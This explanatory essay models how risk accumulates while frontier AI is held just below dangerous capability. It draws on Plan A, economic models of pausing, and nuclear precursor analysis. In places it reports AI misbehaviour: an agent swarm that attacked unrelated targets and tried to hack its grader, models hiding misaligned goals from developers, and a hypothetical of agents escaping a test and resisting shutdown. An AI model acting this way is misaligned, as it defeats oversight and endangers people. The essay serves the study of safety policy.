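# The cumulative risk of holding AI systems just below dangerous capability for years

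## Holding AI at a fixed capability, and how yearly risk adds up

A capability hold is a period in which developers deliberately keep the strongest AI systems at a fixed level of capability, just below the level they judge too dangerous, while people go on using them. Researchers use the time to work out how to make stronger systems safe before anyone builds them. Several slowdown proposals from 2026 include a hold or something close to one, lasting from about a year to a decade.

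During a hold, the most capable AI systems in existence stay in use, with their capability deliberately kept just below the dangerous level. Each year therefore carries some chance of catastrophe, and over enough years the accumulated risk can outweigh the safety gained from research.

### What stops and what continues

A hold stops developers from training new models above an agreed capability level but leaves existing models switched on. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or write code, continues, as does safety research. Attacks also continue, because thieves and hostile governments have not agreed to the hold. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware.

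The most detailed plan that includes a hold on capability is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. It recommends, rather than predicts, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. A Japanese trade-press summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, describes the stages. In 2029 the two countries pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones. Capability then rises under supervision from 2030 to 2035 and stays under a ceiling from 2035 to 2039 while safety research matures. The ceiling is what the project calls top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

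The amount of AI at work in the world would keep growing in those later years, even with capability held fixed. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said the population of AI workers would double once or twice a year, and only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37.

### Where the yearly risk comes from

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down.

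Four kinds of event could turn a year of holding into a disaster:

- In an accident, systems at work on some ordinary task do grave harm that nobody asked for.
- In weight theft, a government or criminal group copies a model and runs it without its safeguards, or trains it further outside the hold.
- In insider misuse, someone with legitimate access turns the model to a purpose such as seizing power or building a weapon.
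- In undetected misalignment, a model that passed its tests in fact has other goals, and acts on them when it gets the chance.

The categories overlap. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident was a precursor, meaning that it shared the first steps of a catastrophe without causing one. Amodei fears a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, which he thinks could exist within 6 to 12 months and could take over much of the internet. A hold would keep capability from increasing, but the misalignment would remain until research removed it.

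Some failures have no precursor. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a model clever enough to notice that its goals differ from its developers' might hide the difference until hiding it was no longer useful, and that developers cannot simply run a test to find out. This is one reason he thinks safety research needs years rather than months.

"Catastrophe" must be defined before anyone estimates its probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of slowdown rules, counts only an irreversible loss of human control. Amodei applies "catastrophic" to damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, from which the world would recover. A 1 percent yearly risk of irreversibly losing control is far more alarming than the same risk of recoverable damage. Here the word means something humanity could not undo, such as extinction or a permanent seizure of power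 by AI systems or by a few people.

### Hazard rates and how they compound

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard, H, is that rate summed over time; at a constant rate it is just h multiplied by the number of years. The probability that catastrophe strikes at some point in the period is

1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718…

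The formula comes from dividing the period into n short slices, each with hazard H/n. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − H/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as n grows. The chance of not getting through the whole period is therefore 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11 percent chance of not getting through.

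| Constant hazard rate | Cumulative hazard, 5 years | Probability, 5 years | Cumulative hazard, 10 years | Probability, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 3% a year | 0.15 | 13.9% | 0.30 | 25.9% |
| 10% a year | 0.50 | 39.3% | 1.00 | 63.2% |

When the annual hazard rate is low, the cumulative risk of catastrophe is almost equal to the sum of the annual rates. At higher rates it falls below that sum, because a catastrophe can happen in year nine only if none happened in the first eight years. For example, a constant hazard rate of 10 percent per year gives a cumulative risk of 63 percent over ten years, not 100 percent.

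This section uses hazards rather than probabilities because hazards add exactly. Suppose, with invented figures, that accidents contribute 0.5 percent a year, weight theft 1 percent, insider misuse 0.5 percent and undetected misalignment 1 percent. If each figure is the hazard that its source adds to the rest, the total is 3 percent, the middle row of the table. Hazards from different years add in the same way. If the yearly hazard starts at 3 percent and falls by half a point each year, reaching 1 percent in the fifth, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 and the cumulative probability is 9.5 percent, compared with 13.9 percent if the hazard stays at 3 percent.

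A constant rate is therefore only a simplification. Better security and monitoring would lower the real rate over the course of a hold. A workforce of AI systems that doubles every year might well raise it, as would attackers who learn.

A monthly limit on risk can sound strict and still allow a large risk over several years. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A single company that ran at this cap for five years would accumulate a hazard of 0.6, which corresponds to a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. With two such companies, the chance would be 70 percent.

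### State risk and step risk

A state risk adds up for as long as a situation lasts. A family in a house with bad wiring, for example, risks a fire every night, so a fire becomes more likely the longer they live there. A step risk comes from making a change, and depends little on when the change is made. If the family replaces the wiring, the electrician may connect something wrongly, but that is about as likely this month as next year.

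The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the distinction between state and step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. For step risks, there is no general presumption for or against delay, according to the entry.

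Gan applies both ideas to AI. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world. It accrues each month because a deployed model has more chances to do harm the longer it stays in use. Step hazard comes from the advance itself, since developers cannot be sure how a more powerful model will behave until they have built it. The size of this hazard depends on how much capability they add, not how quickly.

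Slowing down alone therefore increases the total risk. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the state hazard is 2 percent a year and the step hazard is 0.30 for the whole advance to the next dangerous level. Making the advance in one year gives a total hazard of 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32, or a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. Spreading it over five years gives 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, or 33 percent, because the four extra years add state hazard and leave the step hazard unchanged. Delay reduces the total risk only if research during that time lowers the step hazard by more than the added state hazard. If five years of research halve the step hazard, the total falls to 0.25, or 22 percent, which is lower than the risk of advancing in one year.

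Unlike a slowdown, a hold carries no step hazard while it lasts, because nobody is advancing. Once the hold ends and development resumes, there is still the hazard of the step itself and the state hazard of the stronger systems that follow. The hazard still ahead is the cumulative hazard from both.

The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. If AI were purely a step risk, a hold would add no danger while it lasted, and any research progress would justify extending it by a year. The case against long holds therefore depends on AI also posing a state risk, one that accumulates over time, that is large enough to matter. It seems safe to assume that theft and insider misuse pose such a risk, since the weights could be stolen on any day of the hold. It is much less obvious that hidden misalignment creates a new chance of disaster each year.

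### The argument against long holds

With these terms in place, the argument has three premises:

1. The held systems stay in use, so every year of a hold adds state hazard.
2. Safety research during the hold lowers the hazard still ahead.
3. Each further year of research removes less hazard than the year before, while the hazard of holding does not shrink as quickly.

After some point, holding AI at a fixed capability for another year adds more risk than it removes, so extending the hold makes catastrophe more likely.

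Few people would dispute the first two. The conclusion depends mostly on the third. The rationale for its first half is that if research shrinks the hazard still ahead by a constant proportion each year, it removes a smaller amount each time. At a research yield of 0.2, meaning that t years of research multiply the later hazard by e^(−0.2t), the first year removes 18 percent of the original hazard and the fifth removes about 8 percent.

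The premise could fail in at least two ways. Research might make the held systems safer as fast as it makes their successors safer, so that the risks from both fall together. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard of operating models as well as the hazard of building new ones. Research might also speed up during the hold. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) even in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a very large number of trustworthy AI researchers could do it in a few years. Both possibilities are hard to rule out because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

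So this is an argument against only some holds. How long a hold stays worthwhile depends on the yearly hazard, how much the research achieves, and the hazard still ahead. If the yearly hazard is small and research is productive, waiting could be worthwhile for decades, and ending the hold early would be a mistake. Waiting isn't worthwhile for any length of time if research achieves nothing.

People who favour slowdowns already accept that one can go too slowly, though mostly for reasons other than the risk from the held systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, lists the dangers. The international deal may collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A covert project using the roughly 1.5 percent of computing power that inspectors miss could reach superintelligence after more than a decade. Hardware gets cheaper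 until small groups can train dangerous models. Other threats, such as engineered pandemics, keep accumulating without the AI that might prevent them. He doesn't list the held systems themselves as a danger. Plan A assumes that some of them may be misaligned and relies on control to keep them safe, through guarded data centres and constant monitoring by other AI systems. Any hazard that gets past those controls adds to the dangers he lists.

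### How long the proposed holds are

At the short end, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He is not asking for a hold in the strict sense, since he says pacing does not mean halting training. Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But powerful models would also be in use during the extra time, so state hazard would accumulate in the same way.

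Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a year or two of slowdown is far too short to make the risk very small. He argues that this would take many years and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Plan A's main hold, at top-expert level, lasts roughly five years on the published dates. Alexander gives it about ten, which is hard to reconcile with his own statement that humans might hand some powers of government to aligned AI around 2040. Plan S, the main rival in the debate, would halt sooner and at a lower level of capability.

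At a constant 3 percent a year, and before counting any reduction from research, these proposals carry a cumulative risk of 3 to 6 percent for Amodei's year or two, 14 percent for five years, and 26 percent for ten. It is unclear whether 3 percent is close to the true rate. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world adopts Plan A, which he compares to Russian roulette, though he thinks every alternative is worse. If all of that risk fell inside the five-year hold, it would amount to about 3.3 percent a year. Some of it must come from AI progress before and after the hold, so his figure implies a lower yearly rate during the hold.

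Plan A also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If the yearly hazard stays constant, however low, the probability of catastrophe approaches 100 percent as the years pass. An indefinite pause can be safe only if the yearly hazard keeps falling fast enough that its sum over all years stays small.

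## When another year of holding lowers total risk

Another year of holding lowers the total risk if that year's research removes more future hazard than the held systems add. How long this stays true depends on three quantities: the yearly hazard of the held systems (h), the research yield (m), and the hazard that would lie ahead if development resumed at once, with no hold (A).

### The simplest model

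Suppose that the held systems carry the same hazard every year, whatever researchers learn, and that each year of research shrinks the hazard ahead by the same proportion. A hold of τ years then adds hτ while it lasts and leaves A·e^(−mτ) for afterwards, so the total hazard is

H(τ) = hτ + A·e^(−mτ).

The hazard of holding climbs in a straight line, while the hazard ahead falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The total is lowest where the two slopes cancel, at h = mA·e^(−mτ). Solving for τ gives the best length:

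τ* = (1/m)·ln(mA/h).

The second derivative, m²A·e^(−mτ), is always positive, so this point is a minimum. If h is at least mA, the total rises from the first day, so no hold is worthwhile.

Total risk is lowest if the hold ends when the hazard ahead has shrunk to h/m, because from then on waiting adds more risk than it removes. With h at 3 percent a year and m at 0.2, developers would resume with a remaining hazard of 0.15, which is a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. Many people would find that intolerable, but in this model waiting longer would raise the total risk.

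### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that resuming development immediately would carry a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so A = −ln(0.7) = 0.357, and that the research yield m is 0.2 a year. Then mA is 0.071, and a hold is worth starting only if the hazard from the held systems is below 7.1 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard of the held systems | Best length of hold | Total risk at best length | Total risk, 5-year hold | Total risk, 10-year hold |
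|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 years | 13.8% | 16.6% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 4.3 years | 24.4% | 24.5% | 29.4% |
| 10% | no hold | 30.0% | 46.8% | 64.9% |

In the 3 percent row, research removes 0.065 of hazard in the first year and the held systems add 0.03, so total risk falls. By the fifth year, research removes only 0.029, slightly less than the held systems add. Every later year also raises total risk, and a ten-year hold ends with a total risk of 29.4 percent, almost the same as with no hold. Soon after ten years, holding becomes worse than not holding at all, and at 15 years the total risk is 37 percent.

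The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. If h is 3 percent a year, any hold between three and six years leaves a total risk of about 25 percent, so missing the best length by a year adds very little risk. A wrong estimate of h adds more. A planner who believes that h is 1 percent will hold for 9.8 years, and if h is really 3 percent, the total risk will be 29 percent.

For a given research yield, the best length of a hold depends only on the ratio of A to h. Someone who thinks both are twice as large should hold for the same length of time, though they should expect a worse outcome. A longer hold therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the next step is much more dangerous than the systems already in use, but not for someone who is just more pessimistic about AI in general.

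As the research yield rises, the best length of hold first increases and then decreases. When research is weak, waiting reduces risk very little, and when it is very strong, the needed work is finished early. The best hold is longest at m = e·h/A, where it lasts A/(e·h) years. In the example, this maximum is 4.4 years at a yearly hazard of 3 percent and 13.1 years at 1 percent. Ten years could be the best length only if the yearly hazard were below about 1.3 percent.

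### When research also makes waiting safer

Gan models the same trade-off in more detail, for the stretch of development between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over that stretch, and the hazard rate per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

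Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating a model of capability F, before safety knowledge reduces it. Ḟ is the rate at which capability rises, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both the state hazard and the step hazard.

To put a value on a month of pausing, Gan assumes that the lab afterwards follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway, passing each capability level at the same speed and spending the same share of its computing power on safety. Gan's name for this assumption is the repeated-path benchmark. A month's pause adds w, the hazard of operating the current model for that month. It removes mA, the knowledge gained in the month multiplied by the hazard still ahead. The value of the month is therefore

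mA − w,

which is the break-even test of the simplest model again, with w in place of h.

Proposition 4 of the paper extends this to a pause of δ months. During the pause the hazard of waiting starts at w and shrinks as knowledge accumulates, so it adds w·(1 − e^(−mδ))/m in all. Afterwards every remaining hazard is smaller by the factor e^(−mδ), which removes (1 − e^(−mδ))·A. Putting the two together, the change in cumulative hazard is

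ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m]·(mA − w).

The part in square brackets is always positive, so a pause lowers the risk if mA is larger than w and raises it if mA is smaller. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds δw to the risk.

The numbers Gan then puts into the model come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The project's worked example has a full-speed takeoff of 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. That chance falls to about 40 percent under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan models the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stays constant, and sets the research yield so that the pause lowers the chance to 40 percent. The resulting yield is 0.086 a month, which means a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later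 hazard. The hazard of waiting at the start is only 0.00235 a month.

With these figures, the first month of holding lowers cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Twelve months lower it by 0.875, which is less than twelve times 0.117 because each month removes a share of the remaining hazard, and that remainder shrinks.

A month's pause reduces total risk by less as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 of the 18 it increases it. By then the current model is dangerous to operate, and research has less hazard left to prevent. In this scenario the monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the 18 months, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three. The break-even date also depends on how the lab uses its computers during the pause. If it moves its capability research budget into safety, it learns about twice as fast, and the break-even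 date moves to month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns half as fast, and the date moves to month 14.8.

These results are not independent evidence that pauses work, because the fall from 75 to 40 percent was an input to the model, which guaranteed that research would come out as productive. The fitted yield is about 1.03 per year, five times the figure in the worked example above, so a year of research removes almost two thirds of all later hazard. Gan also notes that other people put the overall danger far below 75 percent; surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. A different research yield would change the break-even date, but a lower overall danger alone would not, because scaling every hazard down together shrinks mA and w in the same proportion.

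The scenario may also understate the value of pauses because it counts hazard only up to the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI, on the hope that such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. If danger continues after that point, A is larger and a month of research reduces risk by more.

### Why the two models disagree about length

Unlike the simplest model, Proposition 4 gives no best length for a pause, because the factor (1 − e^(−mδ))/m keeps growing as the pause gets longer. A pause that helps at all therefore helps more the longer it lasts, and something outside the trade-off, such as a rival catching up, has to end it. Gan proves that, for pauses of this kind, the lowest cumulative hazard comes from either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows.

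The models disagree because Gan's assumes that research also reduces the hazard of waiting, while the simplest model assumes that hazard is constant. In Gan's model, after u months of pause, one more month would remove mA·e^(−mu) of risk and add w·e^(−mu). Both shrink at the same rate, so whichever was larger at the start stays larger. In the simplest model, the risk removed shrinks in the same way but the risk added stays at h, so the risk removed eventually falls below h.

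With Gan's numbers, a permanent pause from the start would carry a total hazard of w/m = 0.027, or a risk below 3 percent over all time. If the hazard of waiting instead stayed at its starting value, the formula for τ* would give a best pause of 3.8 years, with a total risk of about 13 percent.

Gan's assumption fits the catastrophe in Gan's model, which is a loss of human control caused by misalignment. Methods that make the next model safe may well work on the current one too. The assumption fits weight theft badly. Knowing how to align a model does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence agency from copying it, and a thief can train away whatever safeguards the researchers put in. A real hold probably has hazards of both sorts, so it makes sense to split h into a part that stays constant, h₁, and a part that shrinks with research, h₂. The total hazard becomes

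H(τ) = h₁τ + (h₂/m)·(1 − e^(−mτ)) + A·e^(−mτ).

Its slope is h₁ − (mA − h₂)·e^(−mτ), and setting that to zero gives

τ* = (1/m)·ln((mA − h₂)/h₁).

A hold is worth starting only if mA is larger than h₁ + h₂. The table below uses the earlier example (A = 0.357, m = 0.2, and 3 percent a year at the start) and varies only how the 3 percent is divided.

| Constant part (h₁) | Part that shrinks with research (h₂) | Best length of hold | Total risk at best length |
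|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 4.3 years | 24.4% |
| 2% | 1% | 5.6 years | 23.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 8.2 years | 20.7% |
| 0% | 3% | no limit | approaches 13.9% |

The decision to start a hold depends on the total yearly hazard, while the decision to continue increasingly depends on the part that research cannot reduce. A ten-year hold, which looked nearly pointless when the whole 3 percent was constant, leaves a total risk of 20.9 percent when only 1 percentage point of it is constant. Security spending can therefore give alignment research more time. Halving h₁ always lengthens the best hold by (ln 2)/m, which is 3.5 years at a yield of 0.2.

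Treating h₁ as constant is a simplification, because both security and attackers' methods can improve during the hold. The formula is also valid only if researchers apply what they learn to the held models. If they only publish their findings, h₂ does not shrink and belongs with h₁.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Older models ask when to launch superintelligence, rather than how long to stop short of it. In a footnote on earlier work, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimalist one that Damon Binder published in 2021. The world runs a background risk for as long as it waits, and the launch itself carries a one-off risk that safety work reduces. If r is the risk at launch and h the background hazard, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

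e^(−ht)·(1 − r).

Waiting raises this chance as long as the probability of a safe launch, 1 − r, grows by a proportion greater than h each year. If safety work reduces r at the rate m, the best time to launch is when r has fallen to h/(m + h). With h = 3 percent and m = 0.2, that is 13 percent, close to the 14 percent in the simplest model. The two figures differ slightly because research here reduces a probability rather than a hazard. Gan equates the test mA − w with the condition that Binder and Bostrom use.

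Binder's background risk covers whatever threatens the world while it waits. During a capability hold, that includes the held AI systems, which may be the largest threat. The formula also shows why some people would want to end a hold sooner than is good for humanity. A government can fall while humanity survives, so its own background risk, h, is higher. A government that saw a 10 percent yearly chance of losing a war or being overthrown, and cared only about its own survival, would do best to launch at a risk of 33 percent.

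### Lingering at a dangerous level

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a much broader case against standing still. It starts with a world that has only state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Moving faster lowers this total by shortening the time spent at every level.

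If advanced technology eventually becomes safe, moving faster reduces the total risk along the way. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for good at a dangerous level is the worst choice, since the risk then continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

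This argument counts against every hold only if nothing gets safer while technology stands still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. A capability hold is an attempt to create similar conditions by freezing capability while safety research continues. If the yearly hazard started at 3 percent and fell on that schedule, the total hazard would be 0.03 even if the hold lasted forever. How well the argument applies to a hold therefore depends on how much safety research can achieve without more capable systems to study or to help with the research.

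The paper then adds a planner who trades consumption against safety. As people grow richer they sacrifice more for safety, so under good policy the hazard rises with technology and later falls, and faster growth brings the safe period closer. The paper cautions that this is no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, and that sufficiently bad policy could overturn this result.

They also examine transition risk, their name for step risk. They model it as varying with the speed of development raised to some power. Without a policy response, that power determines how speed affects the total risk. If it is 1, speed makes no difference. If it is below 1, going faster is safer, and if it is above 1, going faster is more dangerous. When this is the only kind of risk, stopping completely is the safest course, because the world never takes the later steps.

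Gan's step hazard has a power of exactly 1, which matters once a pause ends. In the repeated-path benchmark, the lab resumes at its old speed, but computing power would probably have kept growing during the pause, so the lab could go faster. Gan finds that if it does, a 12-month pause at the start can lower total risk even when safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds 0.028 of hazard, but the lab spends less time at each of the dangerous later levels, which reduces hazard by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

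That result is fragile. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. If rushing is disproportionately dangerous (a power above 1), even an early pause could add risk through the burst of development that follows it. This worry is usually called overhang, meaning a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump once a restriction ends. In the simplest model, an overhang would make A grow during the hold while researchers try to shrink it.

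### Ordinary deaths are a separate cost

Bostrom also favours short pauses, but for a different reason. He asks which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today. The harm from waiting in his paper is the deaths from existing causes in the meantime, which is easy to confuse with the danger of the hold itself. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he supposes an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may come along later, but the disease can kill the patient first.

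In his basic model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, and 1,400 years left if the launch succeeds. An immediate launch then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching, provided that the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. The more useful results concern delay. For an initial launch risk of 50 percent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

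| Yearly reduction in launch risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months |

The longest delay again comes at an intermediate rate of progress, for the same reason as in the simplest model.

The 2.5 percent is a rate of individual deaths, from which humanity as a whole recovers, as it always has. Treating it as a chance of catastrophe in the formula for τ* would badly overstate the danger of holding. It matters only to someone who gives weight to the lives that a later launch would fail to save. That concern is reasonable, but those deaths should be counted separately from the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves those of future generations for other work. He notes that if future generations count as well, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they lower existential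 risk.

In the worked example, the best length of hold depends heavily on this choice of values. If the held systems carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a year, a hold of 9.8 years minimises the total chance of catastrophe. Someone who wanted only to maximise their own chance of living to see a successful launch would add their 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying first. At a combined 3.5 percent, their best hold is about 3.6 years, which is about six years shorter even though the assumptions about AI are the same.

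The deaths Bostrom counts against waiting can also include deaths caused by AI. Systems just short of general intelligence might raise the death rate, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by helping to set off a major war. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which the death rate doubles to 5 percent a year. In one scenario, with an initial launch risk of 80 percent, that doubling shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

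### Pausing while research is fastest

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the pace of safety research varies. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers must guess what it will be like. Once a system is ready but not yet widely deployed, they can test it directly and use it to work on its own safety, so progress should speed up. It then slows as they use up the easy ideas. In one version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

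The best pause in this version lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly at a point where research slows down. While research is fast, the benefit of another month easily outweighs the harm from waiting, but this can reverse as soon as the research rate, m, drops. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

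This pause differs from a capability hold in two ways, and both probably make a hold less attractive than a pause of the same length. Bostrom's researchers can study the dangerous system itself, while researchers in a hold have only weaker systems and may get less of the jump in safety progress. The dangerous system also stays out of general use during the pause, while in a hold the strongest systems are used throughout the economy. But a hold avoids building the dangerous system before anyone knows how to contain it, and the multiphase model has no separate term for the danger of having that system in the laboratory.

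Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good" and lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. One is the hazard of holding itself, because a pause prolongs the world's exposure to AI systems that already exist. Several others would change the quantities above. If development moves into secret programmes or to less scrupulous developers, h rises. If regulation turns into box-ticking that crowds out real safety work, m falls. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, A grows.

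A pause can also last too long. Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without formally making it permanent. His main concern is that the benefits of superintelligence would never arrive. If a capability hold carries a constant hazard of 3 percent a year, repeated extensions would also raise the risk of catastrophe, from 24 percent at the length that minimizes it to 45 percent after twenty years.

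## Estimating the yearly rate of accidents

The best length for a hold depends on h, the yearly hazard of the held systems. Nobody can measure h by counting catastrophes, because none has happened. Accidents are probably the easiest part of h to estimate, because they leave a record of near misses, and safety engineers in other industries have used such records for decades.

### From near misses to a yearly rate

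An estimate takes three steps:

1. Count the precursors in a year.
2. Estimate the chance that each one would have turned into a catastrophe.
3. Multiply the two numbers, or add up the chances if they differ between precursors.

Ten precursors a year at 1 in 1,000 each give a hazard of 0.01, or 1 percent a year.

The second step is by far the hardest. An analyst lists the safeguards that could still have prevented a catastrophe after the event, and estimates how likely each was to fail. Suppose some AI agents escape from a test and reach the internet. There might be a 1 in 10 chance that nobody notices for weeks, a 1 in 10 chance that the agents then survive attempts to shut them down, and a 1 in 10 chance that the resulting damage is beyond repair. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the escape leads to catastrophe.

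Multiplying these figures works only if each one is the chance that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have already failed. Agents that can evade monitoring for weeks may well be good at resisting shutdown too. If the last two chances are each 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 40, and ten precursors a year give a hazard of 0.25 instead of 0.01.

### What quiet years can show

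If the true hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is e^(−hT). Statisticians rule out a rate at 95 percent confidence if it would have made the quiet period less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−hT) = 0.05 gives

h = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

Five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year, because at that rate a catastrophe within the five years would have been 95 percent likely. Ruling out a rate of 3 percent a year would take a century without a catastrophe, and ruling out 1 percent would take three centuries. The 0.6 is an upper bound, not an estimate, and a planner with any other evidence would normally start with a much lower rate.

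The ceiling also assumes that the total danger stays the same from year to year. Suppose instead that the danger per agent is constant and the number of agents doubles every year. If the first year's agents count as one unit of exposure, the five quiet years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, which rules out a hazard above about 0.1 per unit. But the sixth year alone contains 32 units, so its hazard could still be as high as 3.1.

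Counting precursors does not by itself improve on this. If 80 near misses pass without a catastrophe, that alone shows only that the chance of a near miss becoming a catastrophe is probably below about 3.7 percent. With 80 near misses a year, a 3.7 percent chance again gives a hazard of about 3 catastrophes a year. The precursor method does better only if analysts have separate evidence about the safeguards, such as how often an alarm leads someone to act.

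### How a nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a precursor programme since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, to predict severe damage to reactor cores. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the method. The law requires operators to report every failure of a safety function, and analysts screen the reports for events that could have contributed to core damage. They place each such event on an event tree, a branching diagram that starts with a mishap, such as the loss of outside power, and splits at every safety system into success and failure. The failure rates on the branches come from operating records and tests, adjusted for the chance that operators fix the problem in time. Analysts then add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage to get the conditional probability of core damage for that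 event.

The programme's first report covered 1969 to 1979. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000, about a fourteenth as high. The number of precursors per year had not fallen, so counting them alone would not have shown the improvement. The estimate fell because each precursor was less serious, which Sattison attributes partly to more reliable systems and added protection.

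*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, the same number as in the example above. But one of them, a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant, had only a 4 in a million chance of leading to core damage. Ten events like it would add up to a 0.004 percent chance, compared with 1 percent in the example.

A few events usually make up most of the risk. Of the 74 precursors that Hunter counts between 2015 and 2024, two account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 262 precursors from 1969 to 2005, three of which had more than a 1 in 10 chance of leading to core damage. The programme's own yearly reports add up to a higher count, but the pattern is the same. Those three events would make up over a third of the total risk even if every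 other event listed were as dangerous as its risk band allows.

The method only partly carries over to AI. Sattison writes that risk models must be mature enough to give confidence that they cover the possible accident sequences. Reactor engineers know which failures melt a core and in what order they must happen, but nobody has a comparable list for AI. Unlike reactor parts, AI agents can also search for gaps in their safeguards and share what they find, so one failure makes the next more likely. Finally, core damage has occurred, so engineers can check their estimates against real cases, and it is a much smaller disaster than the irreversible kind at issue here.

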